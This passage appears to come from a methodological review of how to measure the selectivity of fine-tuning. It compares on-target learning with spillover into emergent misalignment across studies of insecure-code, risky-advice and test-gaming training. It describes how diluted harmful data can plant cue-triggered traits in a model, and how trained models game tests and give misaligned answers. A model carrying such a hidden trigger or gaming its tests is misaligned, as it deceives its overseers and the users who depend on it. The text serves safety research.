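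### Curves over the share of harmful data

Several studies of emergent misalignment have varied the share of bad examples while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were incorrect for health advice, and once 75% were incorrect for code.

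Wang and colleagues also tracked several kinds of behaviour as the share of insecure code rose, subtracting the scores of a model trained on secure code to remove drift. The rate of code vulnerabilities exceeded its baseline first, and they conclude that narrow misalignment may emerge slightly before broad misalignment. This is a difference in potency, as in the worked example, but apparently a smaller one. A model trained at a share between the two thresholds would write insecure code with almost no spillover, so its T/O would be very high. The same recipe with more insecure code would look much less selective.

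The low end of such a curve can also look flatter than it is. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge gave it one of the top two grades on a five-point scale. When only 5% of the data was incorrect, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active. Part of the apparent threshold may therefore come from the strict scoring rule.

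In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off more systematically. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each from coding, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct, and ran every combination with three random seeds. They scored the quality of the model's answers in the training domain separately from its moral alignment.

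Domain performance and moral alignment followed different curves. In finance, health and law, domain performance was very poor with 10% correct data, improved sharply by 25% and then levelled off. Alignment suffered noticeably only when less than 25% of the data were correct. In coding, performance improved more gradually with the share of correct data, and the mixtures had no visible effect on alignment. If bad domain answers count as the target of the harmful training, the target again responds at lower doses of incorrect data than the spillover does.

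However, these results can't give reliable half-effect doses. No mixture had more than 90% incorrect data, and misalignment was still rising at that point, so its maximum is unknown. The point labelled 100% correct is the original GPT-4o rather than a model fine-tuned on correct answers, so the first step of each curve combines the effect of incorrect data with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The paper is also inconsistent about small doses. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data badly damages domain performance but not alignment. The results section calls both effects insignificant, while the discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs. The plotted alignment curves best match the results section.

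The threshold for health advice was 25% incorrect data in one study and over 75% in the other, even though both fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten under random sampling would give none at temperature 0.

### Less harmful data, more spillover

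The curves so far rise with the share of harmful data, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which diluting the harmful data made its effect stronger.

In Clarke and colleagues' first experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then added ordinary number lists written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no such effect, so the extra steps don't explain the result.

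They also fixed the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that came from the German-speaking model. The rate of German answers to prompts mentioning Michael rose from 0% with no lists from that model to 58.7% with 30%, but was back at 0% when all the lists came from it.

In a third experiment, on misalignment, the harmful examples showed a model gaming the test for a task, under a system prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. The clean examples were ordinary answers under a normal assistant prompt. Each training set had 970 examples, so every run took the same number of steps.

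| Training data | Misaligned, grading prompt | Misaligned, normal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% harmful | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% harmful | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| 100% harmful | 6.7% | – |

The original model's rate under the grading prompt was 4.3%. Clarke and colleagues reported each run's highest rate during training, which inflates the figures somewhat because the highest rate is likely to be partly due to chance. But this should affect all the mixtures, and it can hardly explain a rate more than twice as high at one fifth of the dose.

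Their explanation is that training on harmful examples alone doesn't show the model which feature to connect with the unwanted trait. The task and the cue (the name Michael or the grading prompt) always occur together, and the model mostly attributes the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the cue rule that out, so the model connects the trait with the cue instead. A simple regression model expresses this as

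L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the fraction of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the cue, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of harmful and clean examples. q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the harmful one. The constants a and c represent the pull back towards the starting model.

With 30,000 examples and the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is 0.03 when all the data are harmful and 0.81 when 30% are. The formula predicts a peak near 50% harmful data, compared with 30% in the experiment, and a smaller q would move the predicted peak to a lower percentage. Clarke and colleagues regard the formula as a simplified hypothesis. For example, it does not predict that 50,000 harmful lists, with no clean ones, were enough to teach Gemma-3-4b-it the trait.

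The share of harmful examples and their number are also different measures of dose. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 harmful lists to learn the trait. The same share could produce a high rate of the trait in a large training set and 0% in a small one.

The type of clean data also matters. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German effect. In the misalignment experiment at 20% harmful data, using mathematics problems as the clean examples reduced the rate from 15.7% to 6.0%. A dose-response curve over data share therefore describes a particular pair of harmful and clean datasets.

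### Half-effect doses on a curve that falls

When a curve rises and then falls, it can have more than one half-effect dose. In the fixed-size German experiment, half of the peak is about 29%, and the curve crosses that level twice, once below a share of 30% and once above it. A four-parameter curve can only rise or only fall, so it could fit only one side, much as the fit for OLMo captured the model's collapse instead of its response to steering.

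Testing only part of the range can hide a peak in the curve. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipe collections with 10%, 20% and 30% poisonous fish dishes, and found that misalignment on questions with a maritime setting rose with the share. But the German experiment peaked at 30%, and without data from higher shares, one can't tell whether the recipe curve would keep rising.

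Steering produces irregular curves too. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three curve shapes across five traits. The effects on autonomy and deference grew until the model suddenly collapsed. Steering towards eager tool use made performance worse at intermediate strengths but produced a new, stable behaviour at high ones. For the other two traits, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour.

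A trade-off curve can still display such results if each point is labelled with its dose. If T rises steadily while O rises and falls, the curve has a hump, and reducing the dose from its highest value would increase spillover. If T rises and falls, the curve doubles back, and two models with the same on-target change can have different amounts of spillover. In either case, the researcher should report the whole curve and its highest point instead of a half-effect dose.

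### How many doses and seeds?

Pinto fitted a curve only if it had at least five doses, covering at least a fourfold range, with the half-effect dose inside that range in both settings. This is a modest requirement, since a curve with four parameters can pass through four points however large their errors are. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves in the data from the earlier study of gains met it.

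A fourfold dose range is narrow for finding the plateaus. With h = 1 and the range centred on the half-effect dose, it covers the curve only from 33% to 67% of the maximum. Covering 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold range. In the two-curve example, covering both curves from 10% to 90% requires doses from 0.11 to 90, or seven doses that are each about three times the one before.

Few training quantities can vary that much without breaking the model, and guessing at a missing plateau is risky. In one example in the Assay Guidance Manual, the data didn't reach the upper plateau, and fixing it at its theoretical value of 100% more than doubled the estimated half-effect concentration. Spillover has no theoretical plateau to use, since a misalignment rate might level off at 20% or at 60%. If the half-effect dose lies beyond the tested range, the manual recommends reporting only that it is greater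 than the highest dose. The trade-off curve doesn't need as wide a range, because any part of it is informative without the rest.

Repeated training runs matter as much as the number of doses. The Assay Guidance Manual warns that samples from the same laboratory run are often correlated, and it averages them into one point per dose before fitting. Likewise, collecting more answers from one fine-tuned model reduces sampling error but doesn't show how much the result would change with another random seed. Saved checkpoints from one run provide many doses with little extra compute, but they all share a seed, and an unusual seed can shift the whole curve.

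Three seeds, the number Ouyang and colleagues used and the minimum in most of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, give only a rough estimate of a selectivity index. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the index varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical seed is off by a factor of 1.6. If the average index is 10, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 31 with three seeds and from about 6 to 18 with five. Non-monotone curves may need more seeds, because the height of the peak and the share at which it occurred both varied in Clarke and colleagues' repeated experiments.

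## How can two training methods be compared at equal strength?

Two training runs rarely produce the same on-target change. To compare methods at equal strength, a researcher therefore usually has to estimate what each would do between the doses tested. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the on-target measure, and the values of T at which to compare the methods, before seeing any results. Both methods need the same held-out prompts and the same judge. The chosen values should be well below the maximum, because two models that both score 99% may have learned the behaviour to different depths.
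2. Train each method from the same starting model over a range of doses, with several seeds at each dose.
3. Measure T and O for every model.
4. For each method, find the two results on either side of a chosen value t and interpolate between them to estimate the spillover there.
5. Compare the two estimates, using the variation between seeds to judge whether the difference could be chance.
6. Repeat the comparison at other values of t.

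If the neighbouring results are (T₁, O₁) and (T₂, O₂), the interpolation in step 4 is

O(t) = O₁ + (O₂ − O₁) × (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁).

Suppose method X produces on-target changes of 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, with spillover of 2, 6, 16 and 32 points. Method Y produces on-target changes of 10, 30, 50 and 60 points, with spillover of 4, 8, 11 and 13. Interpolation gives:

| On-target change | Spillover of X | Spillover of Y |
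|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 60 | 16 | 13 |

X has less spillover than Y at every on-target change below 50 points. A developer who needs 40 points should choose X, and one who needs 60 should choose Y. A researcher who tested only the highest dose of each method would miss this and prefer Y, because they would find a T/O of 2.5 for X and 4.6 for Y.

Errors in both T and O affect this comparison. When T is between 40 and 60 points, X's spillover rises by half a point for each point of T, so if the test overstates T by 4 points, the estimated spillover at a given T will be 2 points too low.

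### When the ranges do not overlap

Sometimes the weakest version of one method is stronger than the strongest version of the other. The easiest remedy is to test earlier checkpoints of the stronger method. Another is to train the weaker one for longer or at a higher learning rate. If the weaker method still can't reach the other's range without making the model incoherent, that limit is worth reporting. Extending a curve beyond its last measured point is risky because spillover may start to climb there.

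Even without overlap, a comparison can be conclusive if one method does better on both measures. Suppose Y stops at a T of 60 with 13 points of spillover, and a third method, Z, has a T of 70 with 10 points of spillover. As long as Z's spillover rises with its strength, Z would have at most 10 points at a T of 60, so it is more selective than Y. If Z instead had 20 points at a T of 70, we couldn't tell whether the extra 7 came from poorer selectivity or greater strength. The same reasoning helps with published results that give only one dose per method.

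### Equal settings, unequal strength

Researchers often compare methods at the same learning rate and number of steps, and regard this as fair. Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, tested this assumption for distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter student wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter teacher supplied its predictions for every token. One method trained the student on all the tokens. The others used only 5% of them, for example those on which the two models' predictions differed most.

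Training on all tokens beat that selective method by 10.1 percentage points of accuracy at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but by 5.1 points at half that rate. Changing the rate shifted the accuracy of all-token training by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, but shifted the accuracy of the selective methods by 2.9 to 17.7 points.

Zhu measured how much each method changed the weights and found that, relative to the learning rate, the sizes of the changes agreed to within 2.2%. The methods' gradients differed in size by a factor of 15.5, but the optimiser rescales gradients before changing the weights. The methods took steps of nearly the same size in different directions, so adjusting the learning rate to equalise step size would not remove the problem.

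The effect was larger when Zhu trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. The gap was 3.6 points (not significant) at a learning rate taken from published work and 34 points at five times that rate. But on a second mathematics dataset, the gap was about the same at both rates tested (10.1 and 10.9 points), though that test had only 325 problems and could have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points. Comparing methods at the same learning rate can therefore be badly misleading, but isn't always.

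Zhu recommends publishing results for every combination of method and learning rate. The study measured only performance on the trained task, but adding an off-target test to each combination would provide the data needed for a matched-strength comparison.

LoRA is an especially clear case because, as Zhu notes, researchers usually train it at 10 to 100 times the learning rate they use for full fine-tuning. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning methods on medical calculations at the same learning rates. At 10⁻⁶, LoRA averaged 18.1% on the medical test, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 53.4%. Comparing their side effects at that rate therefore mostly means comparing a model that learned the task with one that didn't.

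Comparing methods at equal step counts has the same weakness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that accuracy on the trained task rose throughout five passes over the data in nearly all their runs, while harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes and then fell. After the same number of steps, a fast-learning method might be past its most harmful stage while a slower one is still in that stage.

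### Less damage at similar target performance

The main finding of Lin and colleagues is close to a matched-strength result. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming. The table gives the medical score, then the general score, in percent. TALR, their own method, gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

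| Model | Ordinary, rate 10⁻⁶ | Ordinary, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | TALR, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.6 / 33.4 | 50.7 / 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 / 78.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 | 58.3 / 61.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 | 53.5 / 34.3 |

The starting model is the same within each row, so equal final scores mean equal on-target changes. For Gemma, the lower rate gave a slightly better medical score and a general score 41 points higher, so it was clearly more selective. For the two Qwen models, the lower rate also improved the medical score by 3 to 5 points less. That small difference is unlikely to explain all 24 to 29 points of damage, but it could explain some of it if damage rises steeply near the end of training.

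Interpolating to equal strength removes TALR's apparent advantage for Qwen2.5-3B. At the higher rate, TALR's general score is 21.5 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, but its medical score is 3.9 points lower. A straight line between the two ordinary runs gives a general score of 55.4% at TALR's medical score of 50.7%, slightly above TALR's actual general score of 54.9%. Two points give only a rough estimate of the curve, but the calculation shows how much of an apparent gain can come from learning less. For Qwen3-4B, TALR beat ordinary fine-tuning at the same rate on both scores, which is better evidence of selectivity.

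Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the effect of the learning rate. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that if training improves the target by a fixed amount Δ, the damage to general performance is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Strength is fixed in this formula, so it describes selectivity directly. Smaller steps lower the limit on the damage, but never below k₁Δ. It is only an upper limit, though, and actual damage could be much lower at either rate. In their experiments, small rates didn't always prevent the damage, and in some cases they noticeably reduced target performance.

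Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose fixing a capability goal before comparing safety. They compared LoRA with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after training to keep them closer to the changes that safety training made. For each method, they chose the settings and checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the trained task, as a developer probably would.

For Llama-8B trained on school mathematics, LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful answers, while SafeLoRA reached 67.8% with 3.2%. SafeLoRA therefore halved the harmful answers at nearly equal accuracy. SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint gave slightly fewer harmful answers, 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%, so a comparison based on safety alone would have favoured a much less accurate model.

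The advantage was not consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of model and task, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was less harmful than LoRA's and at least as accurate. In five others, it was worse on both measures. In the remaining six, it was less harmful but also less accurate, so the comparison is inconclusive unless the accuracies are very close. Choosing each method's most accurate checkpoint doesn't make their strength equal, and accuracy still differed by up to 8 points. Incoherent one-letter or yes-or-no answers also make some harmfulness rates unreliable.

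### Defences against emergent misalignment

Claims that a defence makes training more selective need the same check. For *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. They then measured misaligned answers to held-out questions from the training domain and to general questions, which gives both results needed for the comparison.

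They tested several defences:

- **KL penalty:** training adds a cost for moving away from the starting model's predictions on the training examples.
- **LDIFS:** training adds a similar cost for changes in internal activations.
- **Persona vector:** the researchers add an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards, so that the weights have less reason to learn it.
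- **Inoculation prompting:** a system prompt asks for evil behaviour during training, and the researchers remove it for testing.
- **Interleaving:** the training data include an extra 5% of harmless examples. In the version called Interleaving++, the researchers choose examples that misaligned models predict much less well than an aligned one, and leave out refusals.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in the training domain, then the percentage on general questions. The untrained model gave misaligned answers at most 3.0% of the time in any domain and 0.1% on general questions, so the table's two figures are close to T and O.

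| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 / 4.0 | 22.7 / 25.3 | 51.7 / 19.8 | 16.8 / 26.3 |
| KL penalty | 25.7 / 0.4 | 8.7 / 2.2 | 35.8 / 1.6 | 6.6 / 2.0 |
| LDIFS | 53.0 / 3.6 | 22.0 / 26.8 | 51.3 / 20.2 | 17.7 / 24.4 |
| Persona vector | 51.3 / 0.1 | 3.9 / 1.0 | 29.7 / 0.2 | 6.2 / 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 53.2 / 1.9 | 18.1 / 16.5 | 52.5 / 9.8 | 14.7 / 17.9 |
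| Interleaving | 51.7 / 0.6 | 21.2 / 2.3 | 52.0 / 4.4 | 17.2 / 1.4 |
| Interleaving++ | 52.8 / 0.3 | 21.7 / 0.8 | 52.4 / 1.5 | 18.2 / 1.3 |

Interleaving++ has the best evidence of a gain in selectivity. It left T almost unchanged on all four datasets and removed more than 90% of the general misalignment. It also had a higher T and a lower O than the KL penalty on every dataset, although the difference in O was tiny for code and medical advice. However, general questions without cues from the training data would miss the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after training on such mixtures.

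T has to be checked for each dataset because the persona vector's effect on it varies. On code, the persona vector removed nearly all the spillover and barely reduced T. On legal advice, it reduced O by 96% but also reduced T by 83%, so most of the apparent protection may come from the model learning less.

The KL penalty reduced on-target change, T, everywhere. Whether it also improved selectivity depends on how much spillover, O, a weaker fine-tune without the penalty would have had. Suppose spillover grows as a power of on-target change, O = cTᵏ. On medical advice, the penalty kept 69% of T but only 8% of O, and weaker training alone could explain this only if k were about 7. On security advice, it kept 31% of T and 7% of O, which requires a k of only 2.2, as would occur if spillover appeared somewhat late in training. The selectivity gain therefore looks real on medical advice and doubtful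 on security advice. Measuring T and O at saved checkpoints from the run without the penalty would give the actual curve.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the domain figures use only 30 questions per dataset, so small differences are unreliable. Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of each defence. For the KL penalty and the persona vector, settings that lowered general misalignment also lowered misalignment in the training domain.

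Tests on harmless tasks confirm that some defences can prevent learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. The models scored 30% to 38% on the three altered versions after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% with the KL penalty. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, while adding the persona vector at the usual strength lowered it to 38.3%. Neither defence always blocks learning, since with either one the model did better on questions in Faroese, a language it barely knew, than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

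### Inoculation and concept ablation

Inoculation prompting roughly halved O on code and medical advice without changing T, so it improved selectivity there. On legal and security advice, it lowered O by about a third but also lowered T, by 21% and 13% respectively, which makes those results harder to interpret.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tracked both sides of the trade-off during training in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, using a prompt that asked for only one of the two traits. To detect small differences, they recorded the probability the model gave to ten fixed responses showing a single trait. When the prompt asked for Spanish, capitalised English answers soon became highly probable, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers levelled off early. The model kept learning capitalisation after it had mostly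 stopped learning Spanish, which a general slowdown in learning can't explain.

Inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts which strongly elicit the unwanted behaviour before training suppress it better afterwards. In their mathematical model, T falls along with O if the wanted trait carries over only weakly from the training prompt to ordinary prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites one of their experiments, in which inoculating against playfulness also hindered learning empathy. It proposes training on any clean examples with prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and keeping the mixed examples in the training set.

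*Inoculation Adapters* also points out that if the target is bad medical advice and the spillover is general misalignment, a method that limits all generalisation will look selective. The paper therefore pairs a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and misalignment, and tests whether each spreads beyond the training data. A method does well only if the wanted trait spreads and the unwanted one doesn't.

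They compared methods in nine such experiments. One method was concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes directions that represent the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. Another was a KL penalty computed on neutral data instead of the training examples. Both gave a worse trade-off on average than the best alternatives, and the KL penalty was the worst of the existing methods even with the best of three settings for each experiment. This penalty differs from the one Kaczér and colleagues used, so the two results don't contradict each other.

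During training, the researchers' own method attaches a frozen adapter that already carries the unwanted trait, then removes it afterwards. The basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but also kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did, so that comparison is inconclusive. A version that learns when to weaken the adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as the persona-vector method, so those two can be compared at roughly equal strength. It suppressed more of the unwanted trait than the persona-vector method did, but the confidence intervals are wide.

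### Mixing weights with the original model

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, has a cheaper way to equalise results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, mix the weights after unlearning, θ, with the original weights, θ₀:

θ_mix = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

The model is the original at α = 0 and the fully unlearned one at α = 1. For each method, they find the largest α at which the model keeps a set share, such as 90%, of its original performance on other data, and then compare how much of the targeted knowledge remains. This compares T at equal O, the reverse of the earlier procedure.

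They tested the approach on models that had memorised facts about invented authors. Their score is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that the model must be given before it can reproduce the rest. A model that needs the first quarter scores 0.75. The table shows two methods on Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the targeted answers less likely. NPO (negative preference optimization) does the same, but its effect weakens as the answers become unlikely. Each cell gives the score on other data, which should stay high, followed by the score on targeted data, which should be low.

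| Share of data to remove | Method | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gradient ascent | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.754 / 0.133 |
| 1% | NPO | 0.498 / 0.120 | 0.738 / 0.254 |
| 5% | Gradient ascent | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.778 / 0.703 |
| 5% | NPO | 0.499 / 0.089 | 0.721 / 0.110 |
| 10% | Gradient ascent | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.702 / 0.492 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.694 / 0.162 | 0.777 / 0.370 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent removed everything, including what the model should have kept. After mixing, it did better than NPO on both scores when 1% of the data had to be removed, but worse on both at 10%. At 5%, it removed almost nothing, leaving the score on the targeted data close to the original 0.774.

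The matching is not exact. In the 5% experiment, NPO's mixed model kept 87% of its original score on other data and gradient ascent's kept 94%, although the stated minimum was 90%. This favours NPO, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between 0.110 and 0.703. The result may also depend on the required share, though Wang and colleagues found the same ranking at several values in this experiment. *GRU* (2025) compares unlearning methods at 85%, 90% and 95%, which serves the same purpose as repeating a comparison at several values of T.

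For a LoRA fine-tune, this mixing is the same as reducing the adapter scale. A researcher could therefore scale down the stronger of two fine-tunes until its T equals that of the weaker one, then compare their spillover without further training.

One assumption here is that the scores change smoothly and in one direction as α grows. Otherwise, a search could miss the best α, or several values could match equally well. Wang and colleagues observed roughly smooth, one-directional change for four unlearning methods on two models, but the assumption may not hold in emergent misalignment, where spillover may appear suddenly.

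The other assumption is that a diluted model fairly represents what the method would have produced with gentler training. Lin and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. One of their comparison methods averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. At the higher learning rate, this method's mean scores across the three models were 40.1% on the medical test and 64.4% on the general tests. Ordinary training at the lower rate reached 53.4% and 69.2%, and scored higher on both for every model. Diluting a heavily trained model therefore made the trade-off look worse than gentler training did.

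A method can thus look unselective after mixing only because it was trained too hard. Training each method at several doses first reduces this risk, because mixing then has to close only a small gap in T.

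## Does emergent misalignment remain when learning of the narrow task is held equal?

Two 2026 studies seem to give opposite answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learn almost all of a narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so stopping early keeps the skill and avoids most of the harm. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found that no run was clearly better aligned than another that fitted its training data equally well. The studies measured learning differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

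### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. To test for misalignment, they had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured spillover as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, which removes any drift the two copies share.

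They counted a model as misaligned if this gap was statistically significant. Of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both random seeds, and three others with one seed. For these seven cases, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant gap and calculated how much of the task the model had learned by then:

task progress = (c_start − c_now) / (c_start − c_end) × 100%,

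where c is a code-security score on held-out tasks, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code.

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without a significant gap | Task progress there | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100.0% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
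| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |

Average task progress was 93%, and it was at least 90% in five of the seven cases. Training lasted about 40 steps, and misalignment did not always appear late. In DeepSeek-V3.1 it appeared after a fifth of the steps, but by then the model had learned nearly the whole task.

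The order also depends on the off-target behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein ran the same analysis with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell in 13 cases. In 11 of them, the models had learned an average of 99% of the task before the fall became significant. In the other two, truthfulness fell when the models had learned only 5.9% and 0.0% of the task, so early stopping could not have helped.

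OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers reduced the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the original gap as 13.4 points out of 100. If that means 1.34 on the ten-point scale, the reduction is only 58%.)

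The lower rate reduced the on-target score by 2.3% and spillover by 76.5%, which at face value is a large gain in selectivity. If spillover grew as a power of on-target change, the exponent would have to be about 62 to produce these results. Either the lower rate makes training more selective, or the task score was so close to its limit that it no longer reflected further changes in the model.

### Weaker separation after medical training

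The pattern was much weaker when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. At the last checkpoint without a significant gap, the models had made on average only 38.6% of their eventual progress, ranging from 4.4% to 72.4%. One model had no such checkpoint. No model could have reached 90% of its progress without becoming misaligned.

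Truthfulness held up longer. It fell in seven models, and the six with a usable checkpoint had made 88.1% of their progress by then.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to overlap between training and test. Some of the unfinished sentences concern human safety and harm, as does reckless medical advice, so part of the measured misalignment may be near-target change. That is plausible, but they also measured learning differently, using the security of the model's answers for code and training loss for medical advice. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between the averages of 93% and 38.6% comes from the subject and how much from the measure of learning.

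### Twenty-nine learning schedules

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in repeated cycles. The researchers hoped that a different path through training might teach the model the financial advice without the broad misalignment.

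They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest difference in alignment within any such pair. A large value would have suggested a more selective schedule. The table shows how this value changed with the number of test questions. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Number | Largest difference, alignment score | Largest difference, harmlessness score |
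|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness benchmark | 24 | 14.43 | 15.72 |
| Harmfulness benchmark | 320 | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.91 | 18.76 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.13 | 4.05 |

Some schedules looked much more selective than others when tested on 24 questions, but the advantage mostly disappeared with more questions, which suggests it was noise. Even the remaining 1.5 to 4 points probably overstate the true differences, because 29 runs make 406 pairs, and the largest of that many noisy differences will be well above zero by chance.

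Across the schedules, higher loss correlated with better alignment, at 0.84 on the 320 harmfulness questions and 0.51 on the 200 general ones. The schedules seem to have moved the model along a single trade-off curve, changing the strength of the fine-tune but not its selectivity.

This null result is narrower than the number of schedules, 29, might suggest. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves, and the smoothly falling ones eventually converged, so many of the runs were nearly repeats. The models were also thoroughly misaligned, with average alignment scores of about 18 on the harmfulness questions and 34 on the general ones. We can learn little from these averages about early training, when Schreiber and Goldstein found their best checkpoints.

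### One curve, two yardsticks

Both results could be correct if the task score saturates while training loss keeps falling. Suppose the odds of misalignment are always a hundredth of the odds that the model writes insecure code, and training ends when the model writes insecure code 99% of the time. If each training example is a single choice between secure and insecure code, the loss is −log T, where T is the probability that the model writes insecure code.

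| Insecure code T | Share of final T | Training loss | Misalignment O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.69 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 81% | 0.22 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 0.11 | 8.3% |
| 95% | 96% | 0.05 | 16% |
| 99% | 100% | 0.01 | 50% |

The same curve can lead researchers to different conclusions, depending on how they measure learning. By task score, 96% of the learning was complete while misalignment was still at 16%, so a researcher using that measure would recommend stopping there. But when runs are compared by loss, lower loss always came with more misalignment. Near the end of the curve, each halving of the loss roughly doubles the odds of misalignment, which resembles the logarithmic relation that Zhang and colleagues found in most of their plots of loss against harmlessness.

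The evidence supports the claim that the task score saturates. DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 200 had reached its final task score by step 8, when its alignment gap was not yet significant. The gap then grew to 4.42 points with no further net gain on the task. With seed 100, the model had made 99.7% of its progress on the task by step 12. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore have equal task scores but very different amounts of misalignment.

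**The claim that loss keeps falling after that point is conjectural**, because Schreiber and Goldstein don't report loss for the code runs. In their medical runs, loss did keep falling late in training. Qwen3-235B had made 92.4% of its eventual reduction in loss by step 20, and Llama-3.1-70B 97.0% by step 32. But loss can also level off early, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-4, another open-weight model, on risky financial advice.

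If the loss had also levelled off in DeepSeek-V3.1, longer training would be less selective by either measure, and early stopping would improve selectivity instead of merely reducing strength. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked internal features, which kept misalignment low during one pass over the data, but misalignment returned when training continued. This result is compatible with both explanations.

Neither measure is ideal. Training loss falls when a model memorises its examples, even if its behaviour on new prompts stays the same, and it also reflects wording and style. A task score based on finished answers misses changes in probability when the score is near its limit. The probability the model assigns to insecure answers on held-out coding tasks would avoid both problems, and researchers could calculate it at every checkpoint.

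### When "not significant" becomes "safe"

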